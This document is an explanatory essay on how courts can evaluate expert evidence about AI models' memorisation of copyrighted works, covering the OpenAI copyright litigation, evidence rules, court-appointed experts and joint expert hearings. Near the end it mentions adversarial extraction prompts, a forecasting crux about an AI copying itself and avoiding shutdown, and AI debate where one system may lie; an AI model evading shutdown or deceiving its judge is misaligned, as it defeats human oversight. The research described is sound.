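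The two counts for books suggest that the experts used different rules. The authors' 108 million chats equal the sample of 20 million plus the 88 million older chats. If their 31 matches include OpenAI's 14, the older chats contained 17, or about 0.2 per million, which is less than a third of the rate in the newer sample. But the older chats date from before the filter, so they should contain more copied text. Early users may have asked for different things, or the early models may have memorised less, but it is at least as likely that the two sides counted different things.

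The filter also limits what the newer chats can show. OpenAI describes four measures against regurgitation: removing duplicates from the training data, adjusting the training process, training the model to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and checking its output. The output check uses a Bloom filter, a compact table of fingerprints that shows whether a sequence of words is probably on a list, without storing the words. OpenAI ran tests to find the sequences its models were most likely to regurgitate and put those on the list, so the filter blocks the outputs that the experts were looking for. A low count is good evidence that the measures work, but weak evidence about whether the model has memorised the articles.

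Both sides can cite the low rate of 1.2 copies per million chats. OpenAI can point out that 999,999 chats in a million contain no verbatim copy of a plaintiff's article, and the publishers can reply that ten billion chats would contain 12,000 copies.

### Forcing the text out

The experts also tried to make the models print the works. OpenAI's expert asked about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. By the 3/*n* limit, the true rate could still be as high as 44 per million outputs, far above the rate in the chats. In a second test, he used adversarial prompts, designed to force the text out, on 19 articles and recovered 2.3% of their content on average. This sample is so small that even if none of the 19 had been memorised at length, up to about 15% of all the articles could have been.

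Experts for three of the publisher groups sent more than 250 million prompts to OpenAI's models, including some it had never released. According to OpenAI, the experts obtained partial copies of less than 2.6% of those publishers' works, averaging less than 4.4% of each work's text. A small percentage can still represent many works, since 2.6% of every million is 26,000 and the news plaintiffs together assert copyright in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

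The authors' expert used more than 5.3 million prompts, nearly all of which gave the model a passage from a book and told it to continue. The longest result was 1,899 consecutive words from *A Game of Thrones*. This is overwhelming evidence that the model had memorised the passage, because no model could guess that many words in a row. OpenAI stresses that the passage is only 0.62% of the novel. The result doesn't prove that the model had memorised the rest, or even that OpenAI had trained it on the whole book, since long extracts from popular novels circulate online.

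The legal question determines which of these tests matters. Law professor Matthew Sag argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that a court should judge whether training was transformative by the outputs a model produces "under realistic conditions". On that view, the chats are the right evidence and adversarial prompts are mostly irrelevant. The Munich judges asked whether the weights contain the work, and for that question adversarial prompts are the right evidence and the chats are mostly irrelevant.

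OpenAI tells the court that a model "does not store any particular excerpt of training data during pretraining". Three pages later, it explains that a model can memorise a passage that recurs often in the data and, when given the opening, may generate the next few sentences word for word. A judge who quoted only the first statement would adopt a finding that OpenAI itself contradicts.

Stein had not ruled on fair use by 11 November, when Hendrix wrote. He had just accepted 56 briefs from outsiders such as Sag.

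### Fair use with and without memorisation

Two judges in California had already ruled on training AI models on books, in June 2025. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria found that Meta's Llama models would not produce more than 50 words of any of the plaintiffs' books, even with adversarial prompts. He therefore rejected the argument that people could use Llama to read the books for free, and ruled for Meta.

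The finding in *Kadrey* fits later tests by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, in which Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost none of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* but could reproduce nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel. It is thus reliable for the 13 authors who sued but would be badly wrong as a general statement about Llama. Chhabria limited the effect of his ruling to those authors. He also warned that training on copyrighted works often "will dramatically undermine the market" for those works. The Class Plaintiffs now quote that passage against OpenAI.

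In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors who sued said that Anthropic's models had memorised their books, and Judge William Alsup assumed this was true without investigating it. The authors did not claim that Claude had given any user an infringing copy, and Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to prevent that. Alsup held that the training was fair use but that downloading books from pirate sites to build a permanent library was not. The parties settled, so no appeal court examined his reasoning.

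Judge Chhabria found that the model in his case reproduced almost none of the books' text, while Judge Alsup assumed that the model in his case contained the books. Both held that the training was fair use because they focused on the text that reached readers. Their rulings therefore offer little evidence of what a model's weights contain.

### A sample of five million and a wrong citation

A third California case, *Concord v. Anthropic*, also involved a dispute about sampling. Music publishers who accuse Anthropic of training Claude on song lyrics wanted records of users' prompts and Claude's outputs. Anthropic produced five million prompt-output pairs without first filtering them for relevance. The newspapers later cited this as a precedent against OpenAI. In a letter to Wang, OpenAI (2025) replied that Anthropic had offered the records, so the judge in that case never had to decide whether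 a company must hand over irrelevant conversations.

Five million records are enough to show that a kind of output is rare. If none contained it, its rate would be below 0.6 per million with 95% confidence. The parties could have agreed on how rare an event they cared about, then used this arithmetic to set the sample size.

The argument over sample size became notorious because an Anthropic data scientist supported her view with a footnote that gave the wrong title and authors for a real journal article. Anthropic's lawyers explained that they had used Claude to format the reference and had missed its mistakes. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen struck the part of the declaration that relied on the citation and said the error damaged the witness's credibility. This was a fair response to careless evidence, but it had no bearing on how many records a sample needs, and a judge who can check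 that calculation has less need to rely on the expert's credibility.

### The judge as gatekeeper

Under the *Daubert* decision, American judges can keep an expert's opinion from the jury altogether if the method behind it is unreliable. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the test. The side that offers the expert has to show that four things are more likely than not:

1. The expert's knowledge will help to decide a disputed fact.
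2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

An amendment in December 2023 added the "more likely than not" standard to the rule. Some judges had been leaving the second and fourth points to the jury, as if they affected only how much weight the opinion deserved. The amendment also reworded the fourth point to focus on the opinion itself, so a judge should exclude an opinion that claims more than the expert's method can show, even if the method is sound.

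The fourth condition is especially useful for disputes about models. A text search of 20 million chats can support the opinion that ChatGPT rarely prints the plaintiffs' articles verbatim in ordinary consumer use, but not that the model hasn't memorised them. An expert who has extracted 1,899 words of a novel from a model can say that it memorised that passage, but would need other evidence to say that users often see it. A judge can spot either unsupported claim by comparing it with the test, without understanding how the model works.

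Reliability is harder to judge when the expert's instrument is a language model. Ordinary software can easily find word-for-word matches, but near-verbatim ones require judgement, so an expert may use a model to look for them. If the model processes 20 million chats and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will produce 20,000 false matches, which would far outnumber a few dozen real ones. Even an error rate of one in a million would produce 20 false matches. People therefore have to check everything the model flags. At a minute each, 20,000 chats would take about 330 hours.

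That check catches false matches but not missed copies. To measure these misses, the expert can hide known copies among the chats. If the expert plants 300 copies and the model finds them all, its miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, provided that the planted copies resemble real ones. The expert should also keep the model version, the instructions and all the answers so that the other side can repeat the work. Without these figures, an expert will struggle to show that the method is reliable.

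Rule 702 applies only when a witness presents the result. To close this gap, the committee responsible for the federal evidence rules published a draft Rule 707 in August 2025. Under the draft, if a party offers machine output without an expert, and the output would count as expert opinion if a person gave it, it must meet all four conditions of Rule 702. Output from simple scientific instruments is exempt. The draft would stop a party from avoiding scrutiny by filing a chatbot's output on memorisation without a witness. But it would not set an acceptable error rate, and without an expert there would be nobody to cross-examine about the error rate.

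Judges can exclude expert evidence for other reasons too. On 6 October 2026 Stein struck a supplementary report by the authors' expert Michael Lasinski and barred the authors from relying on a study of how AI-written books affect the market. His order is one paragraph long (PayAuthors, *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report*, 2026). According to OpenAI, the authors' lawyers had helped fund the study without disclosing it. The other side found out in this case, but neither Rule 702 nor the draft Rule 707 requires a judge to ask who paid for the research an expert cites.

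## Experts appointed by the court

Experts' opinions tend to favour the side that hired them, even when both sides' experts have the same evidence. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review identical files on four offenders and score each offender on two standard risk tests. The researchers told some that they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the gap was much wider on the more subjective of the two tests.

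Records of real trials can't establish that working for one side biases experts, because lawyers may pick experts who already lean their way. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* makes this point about most earlier research. Murrie and his colleagues assigned experts to sides themselves, so selection by lawyers can't explain the gap between the two sides' experts, though it would probably widen the gap in a real case.

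The drift may be larger or smaller among machine learning experts, and the two experts in London both conceded points that hurt their own side. But measuring memorisation involves many subjective choices, such as how long a prefix to use and how many tries to allow, and an expert could slightly favour the client in each one without noticing.

Judges may not notice either. *Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) reports the survey that Dillon cites, in which hardly any of a representative sample of American state judges clearly understood error rates or falsifiability. CSAFE (2025), an American forensic statistics centre, summarises newer research in which judges still underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, though by much less than lawyers or the public did.

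One way to reduce bias in a party's expert is to hide the client's identity. A go-between could send the expert a model and a list of songs, some from the training data and some written later, without saying who is paying or which songs are which. But a party could hire several such experts and call only the one whose result it liked. If each has a 30% chance of reaching a favourable result, a party that hires five has an 83% chance of getting at least one. The court would therefore need to know how many experts each party had consulted, unless it appointed the expert itself.

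### Who appoints them and what they may do

The table compares the main kinds of appointment in four countries.

| Appointment | Who chooses | Task | How the parties can challenge the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 706 expert (United States) | The judge, who may ask the parties for names | Reports to both sides and can testify at trial | Pre-trial questioning and cross-examination |
| Technical adviser (United States) | The judge | Helps the judge understand the evidence | Usually only by argument to the judge |
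| Special master (United States) | The judge | Hears evidence and recommends findings | Evidence at the master's hearings, then objections to the report |
| Court expert (Germany) | The judge, unless the parties agree on someone | Answers the court's questions, usually in writing | Questions at a hearing, or a challenge for bias |
| Court expert (France) | The judge, usually from an official list | Investigates with the parties taking part, then reports | Written comments during the investigation |
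| Single joint expert (England) | The parties, or the court if they can't agree | Writes one report for both sides | Written questions, and sometimes cross-examination |

Special masters are often lawyers or retired judges with no scientific training. None of these appointees decides the case. The judge may reject their conclusions, but a judge who needed an expert to understand the evidence will find it hard to overrule that expert. Technical advisers pose an extra risk because they can influence the judge in conversations the parties never hear.

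American judges have seldom used these powers, and one appeal court wanted technical advisers to be extremely rare. Joe Cecil of the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research body, told CancerNetwork that when he and his colleagues began studying the subject in 1990, they found far more articles calling for court-appointed experts than appointments. In a 1993 report, Cecil and Thomas Willging found that judges who did appoint experts mostly recruited them personally, often through existing relationships (cited in Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001, *Neutral Science Panels*). *Neutral Science Panels* recommends panels of experts only for exceptional cases, because they are expensive, suitable people are hard to find, and the judge may come to depend on them.

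The Munich court refused to appoint an expert in the Suno case, and the London court relied on the parties' own experts. The most detailed evidence on how neutral experts perform comes from a medical dispute.

### Four scientists and 27,000 lawsuits

In the 1990s, American women sued the makers of silicone breast implants, claiming that the silicone had caused immune and connective tissue diseases. Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama managed more than 27,000 of these cases before trial. In 1996 the plaintiffs' lawyers asked him for a national panel of experts because they feared that local judges would otherwise appoint their own panels and use them to exclude the plaintiffs' evidence. Pointer agreed to appoint four scientists under Rule 706, one each from immunology, epidemiology, toxicology and rheumatology.

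A six-member selection panel spoke to hundreds of scientists over six months. It wanted people who knew the field but had taken no position on implants, which ruled out everyone who had studied their effects. The panel spent about half its time checking for conflicts of interest. One candidate said by phone that he had none but would not sign a form confirming it, because he had testified for a manufacturer six months earlier for a five-figure fee. Toxicologists were especially hard to find, since many had worked for the companies. All four scientists who eventually served had declined at least once.

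A court looking for a machine learning expert without ties to a large developer would probably face the same shortage. It could widen the search by dividing the work among experts from different fields. For example, a statistician with no background in language models can judge whether a sample is large enough, which leaves fewer questions for someone who has built such models.

Pointer asked the panel how far existing research gave a reliable scientific basis for concluding that implants cause or worsen the diseases. He also asked whether other qualified scientists could legitimately disagree with the panel's answer. After the parties sent in more than 35 feet of paper, he had each side choose 40 articles for each expert. The parties' own experts also presented their views to the panel. One defence lawyer thought they were more candid in front of fellow scientists and admitted things they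 normally would not have.

The panel reported in November 1998, more than two years after its appointment. Its members agreed that the claim had no reliable scientific basis, and the epidemiologist found no association between implants and any of the diseases studied.

One plaintiffs' lawyer complained that Pointer had told the scientists to apply their own fields' standard of proof, which is stricter than the civil standard of "more likely than not". The complaint has some force, because how sure a court must be is a legal question. An expert can avoid deciding that question by reporting a number. If implants cause women who have them to get a disease *R* times as often as other women, they account for (*R* − 1) ÷ *R* of the cases among women with implants, which is more than half only if *R* is above 2. The judge can then apply the legal standard to the expert's estimate of *R*. An expert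 on memorisation could likewise report how many tries it took to extract a song and let the court decide whether that was too many.

Screening did not prevent a dispute about bias. The plaintiffs' lawyers alleged that one panel member had accepted $750 from an implant maker, Bristol-Myers Squibb, for taking part in an arthritis seminar and had agreed to join the company's research, according to California Healthline's *BREAST IMPLANTS*. Pointer refused to disqualify the scientist but let the plaintiffs' lawyers question the scientist about it at length. He held that the work was unbiased and blamed his own instructions about outside contacts, which were unclear and given only orally.

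The panel cost about $940,000. The court also appointed lawyers for the scientists, who had little experience of litigation, and the lawyers cost at least another $1.16 million. Together, these costs come to roughly $78 for each of the 27,000 cases. The total would be hard to justify for a single lawsuit, but many copyright owners may sue over the same model and need the same facts established.

Hooper and colleagues found that the report affected settlements more than trials. Claims for immune and connective tissue disease lost value, and judges cited the report when they excluded evidence that implants caused such diseases. A defence lawyer said the report gave judges without scientific training "the courage and confidence to rule". In one case, a judge kept the panel's findings from the jury, which awarded $10 million against the manufacturer. The judge later overturned the award for lack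 of reliable evidence.

The panel's main weakness was that it was slow. The process took about three years from the start of selection to the end of the members' testimony, and most members thought firmer deadlines could have cut that to one year. Medical studies remain available for that long, but an AI model may not, so a court that wants a neutral expert to test a model should first order the developer to keep a working copy.

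### What a single expert can hide

The main objection to a neutral expert is that the court hears one opinion on a question on which experts disagree. With opposing experts, the judge at least knows about the disagreement, and each expert has a reason to look for mistakes in the other's work.

Another breast implant case shows this risk. In Oregon, Judge Robert Jones had about 70 of the lawsuits and appointed four technical advisers. Jones's first cousin, a biochemistry professor, found the candidates, and no party objected. The work took about four months and cost $76,000, including the cousin's fees. The advisers wrote their reports without seeing each other's drafts. Three found little support for the plaintiffs' experts, but the epidemiologist thought the plaintiffs' epidemiologists had generally used accepted methods. If Jones had appointed only the epidemiologist, he would have received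 quite different advice. *Expert Advice on Silicone Implants* (Sanders and Kaye, 1997) describes how he excluded all testimony that implants cause immune disorders. He had found the plaintiffs' epidemiology unreliable for other reasons.

Suppose that 70% of qualified experts would answer a question one way and 30% the other. A judge who appoints one of them at random has a 30% chance of hearing the minority view and no way of knowing that most experts disagree with it. If the judge appoints three who work independently, there is a 63% chance that they will disagree, which shows the judge that the question is open. A small minority is harder to detect. If only 10% of experts dissent, there is a 73% chance that all three will give the majority answer.

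Pointer's question about legitimate disagreement helps here, because experts have to describe the views of colleagues outside the panel to answer it. The question was needed even on his four-member panel, which had only one expert from each field, so on most points a judge was still relying on one specialist. One member wished the court had appointed two from each field, which might have doubled the cost.

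It also matters whether the experts report jointly or separately. The national panel produced a joint report, and having to sign the same document puts people under pressure to agree. In Oregon, the separate reports preserved the disagreement but left Jones to make sense of it. A court could ask for separate reports first and a joint summary afterwards.

The two sets of experts reached broadly the same conclusion, as did other independent scientific panels. They read many of the same studies, so they could have agreed even if those studies were wrong. Their agreement is still good evidence that the national panel did not misread the research.

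The parties can check an expert's reasons if they are published. Pointer ruled that the panel members had to hand over their notes, including those in the margins of articles, which dismayed some members who had assumed their notes were private. If a neutral expert handed over the full record of a test on a model, either side could repeat the test, and a mistake would be much easier to prove than one in a scientist's overall judgement of the literature. A neutral expert who tests a model and publishes everything is therefore less of a risk than one who only gives an opinion.

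### Reading the code of a breath test

In New Jersey, twenty people charged with drunk driving challenged the Alcotest, a machine that estimates a driver's blood alcohol from a breath sample. The Supreme Court of New Jersey, which decided the case in 2008 as *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al*, appointed a retired appeal judge, Michael Patrick King, as special master. After four months of testimony, he found in February 2007 that the machine was reliable, provided the State made certain changes.

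The manufacturer, Draeger, then joined the case, and the court sent the case back to King so that the defendants could examine the machine's source code, the instructions its programmers had written. The Supreme Court of New Jersey's interim order in *State v. Chun* (2007) required the defendants to pay for the analysis. Draeger was reluctant to hand over the code, according to the law blog DUI Central. King took further expert evidence, and in November he confirmed that the machine was reliable but recommended more changes.

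The court accepted most of his recommendations in March 2008. The table shows the main technical ones and the court's own additions.

| Problem | Court's order |
|---|---|
| A programming error could make the final result wrong when a driver gave a third breath sample | Correct the code and recalculate the affected results |
| The function that shuts the machine down after a catastrophic error was switched off | Switch it back on |
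| The software allowed twice the proper difference between a driver's readings | Restore the narrower limit and exclude results that fail it |
| The machine's fuel cells weaken with age | Recalibrate every six months instead of every year |
| Later changes to the software could go unnoticed | Lock the code, print its version on every report and announce revisions |

Ordinary tests would seldom have revealed the error with the third sample, because the machine took a third sample only when the first two disagreed too much. But each report also printed the separate readings correctly, so the State could work out the right result for past cases. Courts can order this kind of correction only if a system keeps its raw measurements.

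The court rejected several other complaints. It found no evidence that the untidy programming style had caused wrong results, and it held that a breath temperature sensor was unnecessary. The machine's method of converting breath alcohol to blood alcohol tends to underestimate the true figure for most people.

The code review left the special master's conclusion in place but found an error serious enough to change some drivers' results. Courts should therefore be wary of accepting a system as reliable on testimony alone when someone could inspect it.

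An expert can't inspect a language model's weights in this way, because no programmer wrote them line by line. But developers do write ordinary code around the model, such as output filters. A neutral expert could review that code much as the New Jersey experts did, and run tests on the model itself.

The finding also depended on people following the conditions. In 2013, lawyers for 20 drivers claimed that the State had not revised the software or built the database of results that the court had ordered. Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013) reports that the court rejected the challenge, holding that the test was reliable and the database adequate. In a later case on calibration, the Supreme Court of New Jersey noted that it had accepted the machine as calibrated under a particular protocol. A court that attaches conditions to a finding should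 also appoint someone to check compliance, so that defendants don't have to go to court to learn whether the conditions were met.

The court said in 2008 that it was making no comment on other Alcotest models, so its finding did not carry over to the next machine. When the State introduced a replacement, drivers challenged that as well, and in *State of New Jersey v. Colleen A. Cunningham* (2023), the Supreme Court of New Jersey sent the dispute to another special master. The court later dismissed the litigation. New versions of AI models appear far more often than new breath tests, so a court that investigated each one this thoroughly could not keep up.

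### A secret credit score

An administrative court in Vienna appointed an expert because it could not determine by itself exactly what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose about an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone company had relied on the assessment when it refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The Vienna court had to enforce another Austrian court's ruling that Dun & Bradstreet must give CK meaningful information about how the assessment worked, which Dun & Bradstreet considered a trade secret.

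According to the expert, whose answer appears in the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet would have to disclose the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the company had used the formula it described. There was reason to doubt its account, because the information it had given her showed very good credit, yet the system had rated her unable to pay €10 a month.

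The Vienna court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the law required so much. In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a system used their data, and that a complex formula alone is not enough. It suggested that a company might instead say how far different data would have changed the result. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that if the company claims the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

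The expert's list and the explanation serve different purposes. A clear explanation can still be false, and a customer who sees only the explanation is unlikely to find out. Someone has to compare it with the system itself. Few judges could do that from confidential formulas, so they will often need a neutral expert. The ruling concerns automated decisions about individuals and doesn't give copyright owners access to a model's weights. But a court could use a similar arrangement for a generative model, in which an appointed expert tests the model in confidence and the parties see the method and results.

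An expert's own tools can be just as opaque. In a dispute between two Bulgarian insurers, a court in Sofia has an expert report produced with software that may count as AI. The expert adapted the software to European standards and checked its calculations against his professional knowledge. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, the Sofia court has asked the Court of Justice ten questions about the report, including whether the expert must fully explain the algorithm. EU Law Radar points out that a strict duty to explain would make most commercial software unusable in court, while under a weak one, how much the parties can learn would depend on software licences. To judge accuracy, at least, a court could rely on a test of the software using cases with known answers, chosen by the opposing party.

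## Joint hearings, adversarial collaboration and debate

A judge who appoints one neutral expert may never learn that other experts disagree. Concurrent evidence, which lawyers often call hot-tubbing, avoids this because the court questions both sides' experts together. The experts take the oath at the same time, and the judge leads them through the disputed points one by one.

The method comes from Australia. Edmond (2009), in *Merton and the Hot Tub*, traces it to experiments there in the 1970s. Australian judges decide most civil cases without a jury, and many complained about biased experts. According to the Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016), they also struggled to compare opposing experts, because months could pass between one side's evidence and the other's.

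Some of the largest reductions in hearing time came in cases with many experts. In 2001 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed Australian government decisions, used concurrent evidence in a dispute over the boundaries of the Coonawarra wine region. According to the Tribunal's *A Brief History of Concurrent Evidence* (2004), the hearing took five weeks instead of an expected six months. In a later case about importing eight Asian elephants, 16 experts testified within four days. Some had studied animals in zoos and others in the wild, and their views differed widely. According to a talk by the Tribunal (2006), two who could confer only by telephone still produced several pages listing their points of agreement and disagreement.

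English courts adopted the method in April 2013, on the recommendation of the appeal judge Rupert Jackson. Jackson (2016), in *Concurrent Expert Evidence*, sets out the rule, which works like this:

1. The experts meet before the trial and write a joint statement of what they agree and disagree on.
2. The parties turn the disagreements into an agenda.
3. At the trial, the judge asks each expert in turn for a view on the first item. The judge may invite the other expert to comment or to ask questions.
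4. The parties' lawyers ask their own questions, without going back over ground already covered.
5. The judge may summarise each expert's position and ask the experts to confirm or correct the summary.

The last step is especially useful to judges without technical training, who can find out immediately whether they have understood. In an ordinary trial, a judge may discover a misunderstanding only after publishing the judgment.

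Judge David Waksman, who ran the English pilot in Manchester, told Jackson that the method also stops experts from passing "like ships in the night". Experts on memorisation could easily talk past each other, because one may prompt the model with 50 tokens of a book and the other with 800. If lawyers question them separately, it might not occur to anyone to ask what either expert would find with the other's prompt length, but in a joint hearing the experts can ask each other.

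The 2016 competition case *Streetmap v Google* is probably the English case closest to a dispute about an AI model. The judge questioned two economists together about how to measure searches for online maps. The session took one day, about half the time he would have expected. The economists largely agreed on the economic principles but "remained very divided" on what some of their data meant, according to the judgment, as quoted by the Civil Justice Council. The hearing narrowed the dispute, but the judge still had to decide which economist was right about the data.

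### What the surveys measured

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal studied the method in its ordinary cases, mostly about injuries and illness. By early 2004 it had 26 responses from tribunal members who had used it. All were satisfied, 18 of them very satisfied. Twenty-four found it easier to compare the experts, and 21 thought the evidence was more objective. The time savings were less impressive than in the wine and elephant cases, since 17 members thought the hearing had taken as long as it would have without the method.

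The full study ended in November 2005 and covered almost 50 hearings. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal's *30 Years of Review by the AAT* (2006) reports that members, lawyers and experts were generally satisfied. The tribunal's president said that no other court or tribunal had scientifically evaluated a way of giving evidence.

In England, the Civil Justice Council received responses from 14 judges, 33 lawyers and 51 experts. The table shows how many of those who had used the method thought it had each benefit.

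| Benefit | Judges | Lawyers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better evidence | 83% | 84% | 60% |
| Helped the court to decide | 100% | 94% | 71% |
| Saved hearing time | 100% | 56% | 73% |
| Saved the parties money | 33% | 28% | 45% |

The judges' percentages come from very few people. No whole number of judges out of 14 gives 83%, so the figure must mean ten out of 12 or five out of six. About 50 judges received the questionnaire, and those who liked the method may have been more likely to reply. Jackson found it striking that most of the method's opponents had never used it. Trying it may change judges' minds, but those who doubt it are also less likely to try it.

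The experts were almost evenly split on whether they gave more neutral evidence in a joint hearing, with 44% saying yes and 42% no. The tribunal members were much more positive. The experts may be poor judges of their own neutrality, but the members had no independent measure of it either.

Neither study compared the decisions with known right answers, so neither can show that joint hearings make decisions more accurate. A judge may find a case easier because the experts have explained it well or because the more confident expert has talked the other into silence, and would probably report in both cases that the hearing had helped.

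Researchers could test whether joint hearings lead to more accurate decisions than ordinary cross-examination. They could train models on planted texts, have experts argue about what each model had memorised, and randomly assign mock judges to one of the two procedures. If judges were right 70% of the time after cross-examination and 80% after a joint hearing, researchers would need about 290 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 25 in each group, they would probably miss it.

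The Australian results also come from cases that tribunal members had picked as suitable. The most common reason members gave for rejecting 32 others was that the experts differed in their level of expertise. The survey is therefore weak evidence about a hearing between a developer's engineer, who has worked with the model for years, and an outsider who has only used its public version.

### What can go wrong when experts talk

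Some of the English experts described hearings whose format favoured one side. One testified first, followed by two opponents, and could not answer them until he interrupted to ask the judge for permission. Another summed up the experience as "who dominates wins". Almost 40% said the judge had not asked them the same questions as the opposing expert. The Civil Justice Council recommended that judges consider alternating who answers first and giving each expert an equivalent chance to speak.

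The judge also has to know enough about the field to lead the discussion. In cross-examination, a party's own expert can suggest questions to its lawyer, but in a joint hearing the judge asks most of the questions and may not recognise an evasive answer. One expert warned that a judge who doesn't yet understand the field may not ask the questions that would clarify it. In a dispute about a model, the judge could take questions from the joint statement and ask each expert beforehand for questions to put to the other.

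Edmond doubts that seating experts together makes them less partisan, because experts in ordinary trials often already sit in the courtroom and listen to each other. He suspects that lawyers will respond by hiring experts who won't make concessions, which would make agreement harder. But he accepts that joint hearings can help judges understand the evidence, provided lawyers can still cross-examine vigorously.

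His objection to agreement itself is more serious. Experts usually write their joint statement without lawyers present, and points they have agreed on are very hard to reopen. They may agree because the evidence is clear, but they may also share a professional interest or want to avoid cross-examination, and the judge can't tell from the statement which reason applies. The Getty experts' concessions against their own side offered some reassurance. A joint statement about a model would be more reassuring if it listed the test that persuaded the experts on each agreed point.

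### A court for facts only

In *Proposal for an Institution for Scientific Judgment* (1967), the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued for separating the scientific part of a public decision from the political part. Scientists would argue each side of a technical dispute before other scientists, who would publish their conclusions on the facts and leave the policy to elected officials. People came to call this a science court.

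A presidential task force worked out the procedure in *The Science Court Experiment* (1976). Each side's case manager would list the factual claims that supported its position, and the opposing case manager would accept or challenge each one. Unchallenged claims would count as established. The two sides would argue about the rest, with cross-examination, before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields who had no stake in the dispute. The panel would report its findings and how uncertain they were, but would not recommend a policy.

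The United States never set up a permanent science court. Critics argued that facts and values are too hard to separate, that an official verdict could make an open scientific question seem settled, and that a courtroom contest rewards advocacy. In 1977 the governor of Minnesota proposed a science court for a bitter dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the two sides could not agree on its terms. Farmers who objected to having the line at all had little reason to accept a hearing limited to its health effects.

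The objection about values is weaker for a narrow claim about a model. People with different views of copyright can agree on whether Llama 3.1 70B gives a certain passage a probability above 1% after a certain 50-token prefix, because that is a question of fact. Someone still has to choose the prefix and the 1% threshold, and a court should do so openly, as a legal ruling, before the experts run the test.

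Verdicts can still be premature, because a finding that a model lacks some ability can become outdated as soon as someone finds a better prompt. The task force's claim-by-claim lists would help, because a later tribunal could reopen one claim without reopening them all.

### Opponents who design one study

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together instead of criticising each other's. They agree on the method and usually have a neutral researcher run the study or settle disputes about it. They also write down beforehand what each side expects, so that neither can claim afterwards that it had expected the actual result.

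Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman published an early adversarial collaboration in 2001, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* After reading a description of a politically active woman, many people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig held that this famous error disappears when researchers ask how many out of 100 such women fit each description, and that some people had misread the word "and". Kahneman disagreed, and Mellers acted as arbiter.

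Asking about numbers of women did not remove the error by itself. The error disappeared when the researchers used Hertwig's clearer wordings and also removed some unrelated answer options. Hertwig and Kahneman interpreted the results differently, but they had learned that the extra options mattered, which neither had established alone.

The Cogitate Consortium, a much larger collaboration, compared two theories of consciousness in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025). According to global workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the front of the brain playing a major part. Integrated information theory locates consciousness mainly in a densely connected region at the back of the brain.

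Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment and registered their predictions in advance. Researchers committed to neither theory showed pictures to 256 people for different lengths of time while recording their brain activity with three methods. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronised as long as the person saw the picture.

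Some of each theory's predictions were right, but important ones were wrong. The researchers generally did not find the second burst, and did not find the lasting synchronisation at the back. Neither camp gave up its theory.

A scientist can reasonably refuse to concede after a failed prediction, because a prediction usually depends on extra assumptions, for example that the equipment could detect the signal. Suppose two scientists each think a theory has an 80% chance of being true. If the theory and the extra assumption are both true, the prediction must succeed; otherwise it fails half the time. After a failure, a scientist who was 95% sure of the assumption should lower the theory's chance to about 17%, while one who was only 60% sure should lower it to about 62%.

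In disputes about models, the parties can check many of the extra assumptions in advance. If a chatbot doesn't reproduce a song's lyrics, the song's owner can blame the output filter, the prompt or bad luck. The parties can rule out all three explanations by testing the weights directly with an agreed prompt and calculating the probability of the lyrics. If the owner's expert predicted a probability above 1% and the developer's expert predicted one below one in a million, the result will contradict at least one of them.

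It is much harder to agree on a decisive test when the disputed event is far in the future. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved far towards the other, and the median estimate of the probability was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

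The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, even this would narrow the gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point, from about 20. The groups disagreed mostly about what would happen after such a finding. They were closer on the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the worried group at 40%.

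An adjudicator could ask each expert at the start of a case what result would change their mind. If neither can name one, there is little point in paying for more tests.

### Debate before a judge who knows less

AI researchers have studied how a judge can decide between parties who know more than the judge does, because people may soon have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a less informed judge picks the winner. They hoped it would be harder for one system to lie than for the other to expose the lie.

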